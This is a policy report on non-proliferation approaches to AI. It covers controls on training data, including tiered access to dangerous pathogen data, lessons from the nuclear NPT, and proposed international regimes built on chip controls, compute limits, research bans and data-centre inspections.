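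Developers of AI agents also need training exercises, such as a faulty program with a set of tests that show whether the agent has repaired it. Scher includes high-quality exercises among the things that laboratories could protect from rivals. Companies already have a reason to keep them private, because they are valuable. But a rival with good programmers, or a good model, can write its own, so secrecy mainly means that the rival must spend time and money. Finding out how a newly altered virus behaves takes more time and money, because someone has to do the experiment.

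A government can best control any type of data before its owners publish it. It is difficult to check afterwards what data a developer has used. Researchers have proposed ways to verify that a model learned from a particular dataset, but Scher says these need more work before inspectors could rely on them.

### Military and personal data

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that non-proliferation policy has focused on the wrong inputs. The neural networks behind today's models date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the software and chips that run them have many other uses. They think an AI system's training data is what distinguishes it. They also think policymakers worry too much about AI's hypothetical help with biological weapons and too little about surveillance and targeting, for which armies already use AI. One of their examples is Lavender, which relies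 on personal information and which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest restricting the data used to build systems for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and military command. The US Munitions List may already cover some of this data. Restricting data makes good sense for narrow military systems, because a developer can hardly train a model to recognise a particular radar without pictures or detailed simulations of it, and few people have those. It makes less sense for a general model that can write attack code, because the model can learn to program from public code.

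Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about personal data in commercial models. Developers train these models on web pages and sometimes on data from brokers, and attackers can extract some of the personal data from a model's answers. An enemy could use such a model to find or profile people. The researchers therefore want policymakers to consider removing personal information from training data and keeping military systems separate from commercial models. They would also extend restrictions on personal data to the models trained on it. China's draft export catalogue takes a similar approach to models trained on sensitive national data.

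Removing all personal information from web text would be extremely difficult, because news, history and court records are full of named people. A foreign intelligence service also has better sources than a chatbot, such as commercial location data, which is far more precise than what a language model retains from old web pages. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes an investigation in which *WIRED* obtained phone location data from an American broker. The data included 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons.

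The Justice Department's rule restricts such sales. It covers bulk sensitive data about Americans, such as health records, precise locations and genetic data, and data related to the US government. Americans may not sell this data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies with certain links to them. Americans who give vendors, employees or investors from these countries access to the data must follow set security requirements. According to White & Case (2026), all parts of the rule have been in force since 6 October 2025.

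The rule is mainly a defence against spying and blackmail, but the department also justifies it on the grounds that AI makes large datasets easier to exploit. In 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues complained that the executive order behind the rule did not extend to models. The final rule partly fixes this. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting the Transfer of Certain Sensitive U.S. Person* explains that providing AI-generated information can count as a prohibited sale if the recipient knows the algorithm and can use it to recover people's identifiers. The regulation's examples, which CustomsMobile's *§ 202.301* reproduces, include a chatbot that can disclose the bulk personal data it was trained on. Because the rule governs access to records, it is poorly suited to controlling a model that has learned general patterns from the data but can't reveal anyone's records.

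The department tried to limit the rule's harm to medicine. An American drug company may send trial data to a Chinese regulator that needs it to approve a drug, as long as the data does not identify the patients. The exemption does not cover hiring a Chinese firm to store and organise the data, unless Chinese law requires it. The department also exempts clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration and work under federal grants. These exemptions make the rule less harmful to research, but a laboratory has to work out which one applies before it shares anything.

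### Tiered access to dangerous biological data

Biology has the most detailed proposal for keeping training data from spreading. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, report that more than 100 researchers supported action to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. A longer paper by an overlapping group, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

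| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of how animal viruses cross between species, survive or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
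| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Advance screening of users, in a secure computing environment |

The proposal assumes that a model without such data is less able to help design a dangerous virus. Some evidence supports this. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some members of the group then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other such sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

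The second experiment also shows why leaving dangerous data out of a model's training is not enough. Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone who can download both the model and the missing data can train the model on that data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control new data before it becomes public, but would leave existing data alone because recalling it would be impractical.

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that held the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would stay in this environment. Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets approved researchers analyse English patient records without taking copies. These systems have not yet handled large AI training runs,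 which would need far more computing power.

Controlling dangerous biological data looks more feasible than controlling algorithms. The most dangerous measurements come from specialised laboratories that already follow safety rules, and the experiments are expensive to repeat. A regulator could identify the data before anyone publishes it, and the controls would affect very few biologists.

The plan could fail if models no longer need the restricted measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data on what viruses do, because predicting this from a genetic sequence alone is hard. But some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow and spread, and many sequences are public. The group accepts that it would have to revise the levels if this approach worked generally.

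Governments could also restrict the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the plan with one from NTI that would base access to a biological AI tool on how dangerous the tool is. Such limits would help most with tools that run on their developer's servers. Data controls have an advantage for open-weight models. If the most dangerous data is unavailable, a developer can publish a model with less fear that someone will retrain it to design a pathogen.

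### What the controls would cost science

Researchers have reason to expect delays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data from the projects it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees can take months to decide, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. A student with a three-year grant could spend a large part of that time waiting for permission.

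The group proposes an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write precise rules, guarantee a decision by a deadline and let scientists appeal to a neutral body. Its rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, which many existing American biosafety policies leave out. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting it, ideally with a simple online tool. Congress would pay for a shared secure environment, since a small laboratory could not afford its own.

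Some of the proposed security methods would have other drawbacks. Monitoring software can mistake an unusual but legitimate project for theft. Planting fake records can reveal an intruder who opens them, but a scientist who used one by accident could get a wrong result. At the highest levels, users would also have to accept facial recognition or surveillance of how they type and move a cursor.

The restrictions would do the most harm during an epidemic, when scientists in many countries need to compare new variants within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. To be useful, this exception would have to take effect almost automatically. It would therefore release data about viruses already spreading among people, and nobody could restrict that data again once it was public.

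Rules in one country would also do little if a laboratory elsewhere published the same kind of measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues think the plan can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They are fairly hopeful that countries will do so, because no government benefits when AI makes it easier for others to create a pandemic.

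## What does the nuclear bargain teach?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is one of the few sets of security rules ever to bind nearly every country. It dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 member states. Most of them gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament.

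### The terms of the treaty

The treaty has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out these main obligations:

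| Article | Members it binds | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nobody nuclear weapons, and do not help other states to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept international safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material |
| III | All | Export nuclear material and special equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards |
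| IV | All | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible |
| VI | All | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |

The states without weapons make much more exact promises than they receive. A new member must have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. Article IV specifies no amount of money or equipment, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament.

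The drafters also misjudged one of the benefits. Article V promised non-nuclear states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but nothing came of this.

A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

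### Atoms for Peace

The idea of trading technology for restraint is older than the treaty. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international oversight. This led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'*, describes the agency's two main jobs. Its safeguards staff check that countries do not misuse civilian plants or divert material from them, and its technical cooperation staff help countries use nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and a co-author point out that Atoms for Peace was also a Cold War strategy, meant to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

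American officials knew the risk. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a government study of international control, had concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy needed the same industry and technology. Power reactors produce plutonium as they run, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb.

By the early 1960s many experts expected the bomb to spread widely. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud notes in a 2023 *Asterisk* essay comparing nuclear weapons and AI. Kennedy's defense secretary had named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then, India and South Africa got it later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

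### India's test and the suppliers' response

The treaty was weak at first. France, China and several other countries with weapons programmes stayed out until the 1990s. In 1974 India, which has never joined, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

Suppliers tightened their rules in several steps. In 1974 they published a "trigger list" of items that a country could export only under IAEA safeguards. The main exporters also began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The rest of the group didn't adopt this condition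 until 1992, so for 14 years a buyer who disliked the American terms could look for another supplier.

Nuclear inspections improved after they failed in Iraq. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a country declares its own nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. The protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counted 140 states that had accepted it.

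For Robichaud, this history is encouraging because it shows that weak early rules can grow stronger after a warning. But the nuclear rules took about three decades to mature. A bomb design from 1945 still works, and so does the limit on the material it needs, while a limit on AI training compute can lose most of its effectiveness in three years.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about whether the promise in Article IV undermined the rest of the treaty. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) draws on a compilation of more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann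 concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. It found a link between weapons programmes and the agency's aid with the fuel cycle, the steps by which a country makes and reprocesses reactor fuel. The IAEA, which also inspects nuclear plants, may therefore have helped some governments towards a bomb.

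A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, so both findings could partly reflect governments that sought agreements because they wanted weapons.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different result by counting power reactors instead of agreements. Miller treats a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction:

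| Measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8 percent | 51.5 percent |
| Chance of US sanctions in a year of weapons work | 29 percent | 8.9 percent |

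The first row rests on very few cases, although it seems to support Fuhrmann. Miller counts four new weapons programmes in 780 yearly observations of countries with an energy programme, and eleven in 5,418 observations of countries without one. If only operating reactors count, the figures are one and fourteen, and countries with reactors appear slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. Energy programmes are also more common in rich industrial countries, which could build a bomb more easily anyway. After Miller allows for wealth and industry, an energy programme raises the odds of seeking a bomb by about 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

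Miller's data are good evidence against a large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. The two studies also measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They gained contacts and perhaps training, but no power station that depended on foreign suppliers.

This dependence is central to Miller's explanation. When the study appeared, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that secretly worked on a bomb risked losing the fuel for its power stations. Intelligence agencies could also monitor its reactors and foreign contracts. About 48 percent of American assessments of weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy were overestimates, compared with 15 percent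 for other countries. These figures come from declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

Sweden shows how the dependence could grow. It began its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to get plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and using those reactors to make a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept that fuel cheap and supplied it under safeguards, and Sweden eventually gave up on building a bomb.

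The United States controlled the fuel for Taiwan's nuclear plants and could threaten to withhold it. Taiwan expected these plants to supply half of its electricity, so most officials at a meeting in 1977 wanted to accept American demands. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both governments dropped their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Miller admits that these are easy cases, because both governments were friendly to the United States and relied on it in many other ways.

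Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often have seriously held back weapons work in developing countries. But India, Pakistan and South Africa all used energy programmes to justify plants that later made material for bombs. The kind of help seems to matter more than the amount. A country with its own enrichment plant can keep producing fuel if foreign deliveries stop. In AI, remote use of a model resembles imported fuel, because the provider can cut it off, while a chip factory is more like the enrichment plant.

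### Other reasons for restraint

Access to reactors explains only part of why so few countries built the bomb. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it, and lists several things that influenced them.

Security guarantees reduced the benefits of having nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances.

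States that sought nuclear weapons risked sanctions and military attack. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, but the prospect of them may deter others. The great powers applied pressure unevenly. According to Miller, the United States never threatened France with sanctions, and waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

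Horror at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of their region, which assured each of them that its neighbours were not building a bomb. Robichaud thinks the norm against nuclear weapons may have mattered more than the guarantees, controls and threats. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these measures from those of the norm, because they mostly influenced the same countries at the same time.

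Security guarantees would be hard to adapt to AI. An American promise to defend South Korea can provide much of the protection that South Korean nuclear weapons would. But a country might also expect medical research, software and economic growth from AI, which no military promise can replace, so its government would need a different reason to accept limits.

### The bargain under strain

States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers neglect Article VI. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about disarmament but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft.

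The most important dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. In September, the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

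By November, Iranian MPs were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of the IAEA called withdrawal unwise and said inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station, Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı* (2026) reports.

Some governments will see these events as the story of a country that broke its promises and suffered for it, while others will see that safeguards did not protect declared sites from attack. A government invited to declare its data centres to an international agency might worry that it was giving its rivals a list of targets.

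### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Nuclear inspectors have something unusually convenient to measure. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material a country could make one bomb from. For highly enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Some physicists think a skilled designer would need much less, but these figures give inspectors a fixed standard for deciding how much missing material should worry them.

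Enrichment also roughly separates civilian from military material. Most power reactors use uranium containing less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. If an inspector finds highly enriched uranium in a country that has declared only ordinary power stations, something is wrong.

Unlike nuclear material, AI chips have no clear line between civilian and dangerous uses. Companies buy them by the million for ordinary business, and the same processor can recommend films or train a dangerous model. An inspector who finds a thousand H100s therefore learns very little about what their owner intends.

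The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty set the significant quantity at 20,000 H100s because that many could train such a model in five months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about 93 H100s could do the same job after three years. An equivalent change in nuclear physics would reduce the significant quantity of uranium-235 from 25 kilograms to 116 grams.

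Inspectors would also have to become far more accurate. The world has computing power equal to about 20 million H100s. 20,000 H100s is one in a thousand of that total, while 93 is about one in 215,000. No accounting system that covers ordinary commercial goods in dozens of countries is likely to be that accurate. The sixfold rate is uncertain, but even at a fourfold rate the number would fall to about 310.

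### Is non-proliferation the wrong frame?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that these differences make the nuclear model useless for AI. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country can do without it. AI has uses in almost every industry. Countries denied AI would therefore lose much more than countries denied nuclear power, and would try harder to get round the rules.

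The article also points out that even one old nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Export controls on AI can therefore give the leader extra time, but cannot divide countries into those that have the technology and those that don't. This matches the record of the chip controls, which have left Chinese developers months behind but with strong models of their own.

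The article's remaining objection is that AI has no scarce input comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium. It treats the dominance of a few chip companies as temporary and cites smuggling as evidence that people can evade even tight controls. This objection is less convincing because it makes nuclear material sound like a rare mineral. Uranium ore is fairly common, and countries make plutonium in reactors. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because few countries have the plants to produce them. Similarly, silicon is common, but few factories can make advanced chips from it.

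The nuclear bottleneck may even be weaker than the AI one. Miller cites research showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that most countries that developed their own did so undetected. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder to build. Belfield found that many steps of the AI supply chain also involve fewer companies than the nuclear trade does.

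Robichaud accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ in many ways, but thinks regulators can still learn to look for the choke point. For AI this is probably computing power, since outsiders can locate and observe the large clusters that train the best models. On this view, the analogy only has to hold for the scarce physical input, so it can be useful even if AI is not a weapon and model files do not behave like uranium.

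That is a fair defence of export controls and inspections at chip factories, which resemble the nuclear suppliers' rules, but a weaker one of a full bargain like the NPT. The treaty could offer countries reactors because inspectors had a workable, if imperfect, way to tell a power programme from a bomb programme. A government that offers chips for peaceful purposes has no equally good way to check how the buyer uses them.

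An AI Frontiers article proposes building instead on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that most countries already have. Standards work well when users want the technology to be safe, as airlines and passengers do. They would do little to stop a group that wants help with a cyberattack. The article's claim that AI is "not a weapon at all" is also harder to defend given the hacking abilities that Anthropic's Mythos preview showed the following year.

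Hatz and a co-author share some of these doubts. They argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, that nobody can yet reliably verify the safety of an advanced system, and that competition makes it hard for the leaders to make credible promises of restraint. They add that chip restrictions could deepen Cold War-style divisions and provoke an arms race. They would still keep the idea of non-proliferation but apply it to dangerous abilities. Under the "if-then commitments" they discuss, developers could continue working until tests showed that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, such as being able to help design a pathogen.

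A capability threshold would not become obsolete when algorithms improved, because it measures what a model can do and not how many chips its developer used. But inspectors could apply it only to models that developers submitted for testing. A secret project would submit none, so inspectors would still need a way to find its chips.

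## What regimes have been proposed for AI?

Most proposals for an AI regime start with chips, because inspectors can find and count them. Under some proposals, chip-supplying countries would form a club that sells only to states with acceptable AI rules. Others would stop the largest training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China.

### Clubs of chip suppliers

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would turn the American chip controls into a treaty among the United States and the allies that help make advanced chips. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that an International AI Agency had not found compliant. To comply, a country would have to require its frontier developers to tell the government before starting a very large training run, secure the model against theft and let outsiders test it before release. In 2024, governments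 treated 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for such rules.

The agency would grow out of the institutes that several governments have set up to test AI models. It would begin by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers found. Later it would monitor data centres remotely by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the agency would not learn what the chip was computing. Inspectors would come last, and Belfield points out that the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree its model rules for inspections.

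Under the plan, a country that broke the rules could not import new chips until it complied again. Belfield expects this to hurt because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't usefully stockpile them. But a violator would keep the chips it already has, and these become more useful as algorithms improve. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Belfield also thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, but Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶, which suggests that developers can make a lot of progress without runs that large.

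*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar club, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous AI from non-members. Besides chips, they could control chipmaking equipment, large amounts of rented computing power and the weights of high-risk models. The regime would not cover models without dangerous abilities.

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, and so proposes a central organisation that would write standards for each member to put into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A member that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

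Expulsion would work better against a country that buys chips than against one that supplies them. The club could hardly expel the United States or the Netherlands, home of ASML, without damaging its own supply.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three kinds of protection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights from theft. AI security means building safeguards into models so they do not help a user make a weapon. Each government would mostly apply these measures to its own companies. Any government could join, since all have reason to fear terrorists.

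*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to deter rival great powers from seeking dominance through AI, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To make this less likely to start a war, states would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. This needs no international inspectorate, but each government has to judge for itself how close its rivals are to dominance, and it may be wrong.

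Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants governments to control chips, the data centres that house them and the models trained there. His *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) uses the control of nuclear materials as a template. Part of the reasoning, given in CNAS's *AI’s Gatekeepers Aren’t Prepared for What’s Coming* (2023), is that AI used to spread quickly, but the shift to very large models has concentrated it in fewer hands. An article in Foreign Policy (2023) warned that controlling chips alone would leave the other routes to a model open.

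### A halt for everyone

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop all training above a set number of operations. The chips would enforce part of the limit. For example, a chip might stop after a certain amount of work unless it received a new licence, or connect only to a small, fixed group of other chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, limit production and exports, and require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Auditors would check supply chains and computing logs, and regulators could seize illegal chips or fine a data centre. By the paper's own account, some of the hardware is not ready.

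The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Its main limits are:

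| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10²² operations, up to those limits | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only at a declared and monitored site |
| Research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Prohibited or monitored |

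The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a twentieth of the number Belfield attributes to GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody could recall those with public weights.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed. The group hopes nearly all other countries would join under their leadership. Members would have 120 days to gather their larger groups of chips at declared sites. They would then update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

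A member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the member give up its hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would permit cyberattacks and military strikes on AI projects in member and non-member countries. Non-members would find it very hard to buy chips or the machines for making them.

| Proposal | Restricts | Members | Checks | Violators |
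|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Chips, with safety rules for large training runs | US and allies, probably without China | Chip registry, remote monitoring, later inspections | No new chips |
| O'Keefe | Chips, rented computing power, risky weights | Mainly US and democratic allies, others may join | Inspections, peer review, intelligence | Expulsion, loss of chips and software |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Chips, weights, dangerous uses of models | Any government | Chip tracking, some openness about data centres | Denial for terrorists, sabotage for rival powers |
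| Scharre | Chips, data centres, models | Governments that control the supply | Oversight of chips and data centres | Denial of chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips and training compute | All countries, ideally | Limits built into chips, registry, audits | Seizure of chips, fines |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training compute, research | All countries, led by the US and China | Inspectors, intelligence, interviews, informants | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |

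### Why restrict research as well as chips?

A regime that covers only chips leaves scientists free to think, talk and publish as they like, because inspectors deal with factories and data centres. It can also set a precise limit on computing operations, but better algorithms let developers do more below that limit.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limit on permitted operations as models match the previous best performance with less compute. This is sensible, but there is less and less room for further reductions.

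Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100s because so few chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming that they run at half of their peak 8-bit speed. Suppose that the treaty restricted chips but let research continue. The time that 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model would fall as follows:

| Years of further research | Algorithms improve 3× a year | 6× a year |
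|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, and the sixfold rate is the later estimate by Ho and colleagues. At the sixfold rate, governments would have to lower the limit to fewer than three H100s after one year and to less than half of one after two. They would then be regulating ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

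Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could make the limit much too high before inspectors noticed.

One proposed treaty would ban or monitor research on better AI chips, more efficient training and training spread over many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. An international technical body would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make general AI more capable.

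The ban could be useful without stopping all progress. At an improvement rate of sixfold a year, a limit on operations becomes ten times looser in about fifteen months. If the ban slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, this would take nearly six years.

But the ban would intrude on people's lives much more than chip controls do. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries, and auditors from both would work inside some organisations. Governments would track where former AI researchers worked. A ban on publishing would also have to pass the strict test that US courts apply to prior restraints.

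Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the race to superintelligence could leave a few people with far more power than the treaty would give any government. This argument is strong only for readers who already think someone may soon build superintelligence.

None of these plans would restrict the spread of ordinary text or images. Scher and colleagues' plan comes closest to covering all three inputs, because inspectors would review the data for larger training runs and could forbid new methods of producing or selecting it. Plans that protect weights make it harder to steal a model but do not stop anyone from discovering how to train a similar one.

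Some critics would put less effort into such controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as models spread, it matters less whether an adversary can get computing power and more whether defenders have made their systems hard to misuse. On this view, AI policy should look more like fraud prevention than nuclear non-proliferation. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders can eventually win, as they may in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. The two approaches are compatible, since defenders can use any time gained through controls to protect their systems.

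### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 50,000 chips and says the centre only runs existing models for customers. Inspectors would first check the chips against the register, including their serial numbers and how the operator has connected them. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing.

Scher and colleagues suggest using instruments outside the chips to measure power use, heat and network traffic, and sealed cameras to show whether anyone has moved equipment. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some to check that the results matched. They could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running it does, so slower cables would hinder training but leave most ordinary use possible.

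That last method may work less well as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. During this training, a model spends only some of its time updating its weights and much of it producing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

Before any permitted training run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to submit all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The developer would also have to hand over copies of the model on request. These copies would help inspectors spot unexpected abilities, but they would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

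Chips that reliably report their own activity could replace many of the visits, but they do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chips that could resist secret cheating by a capable government. They hope the industry could then produce these chips, or modify existing ones, in another year or two. Until then, the treaty would require inspectors to be present continuously. If the inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

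Military and intelligence data centres are harder to inspect because their owners will not want foreigners inside. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get governments to agree, but a government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at a military site.

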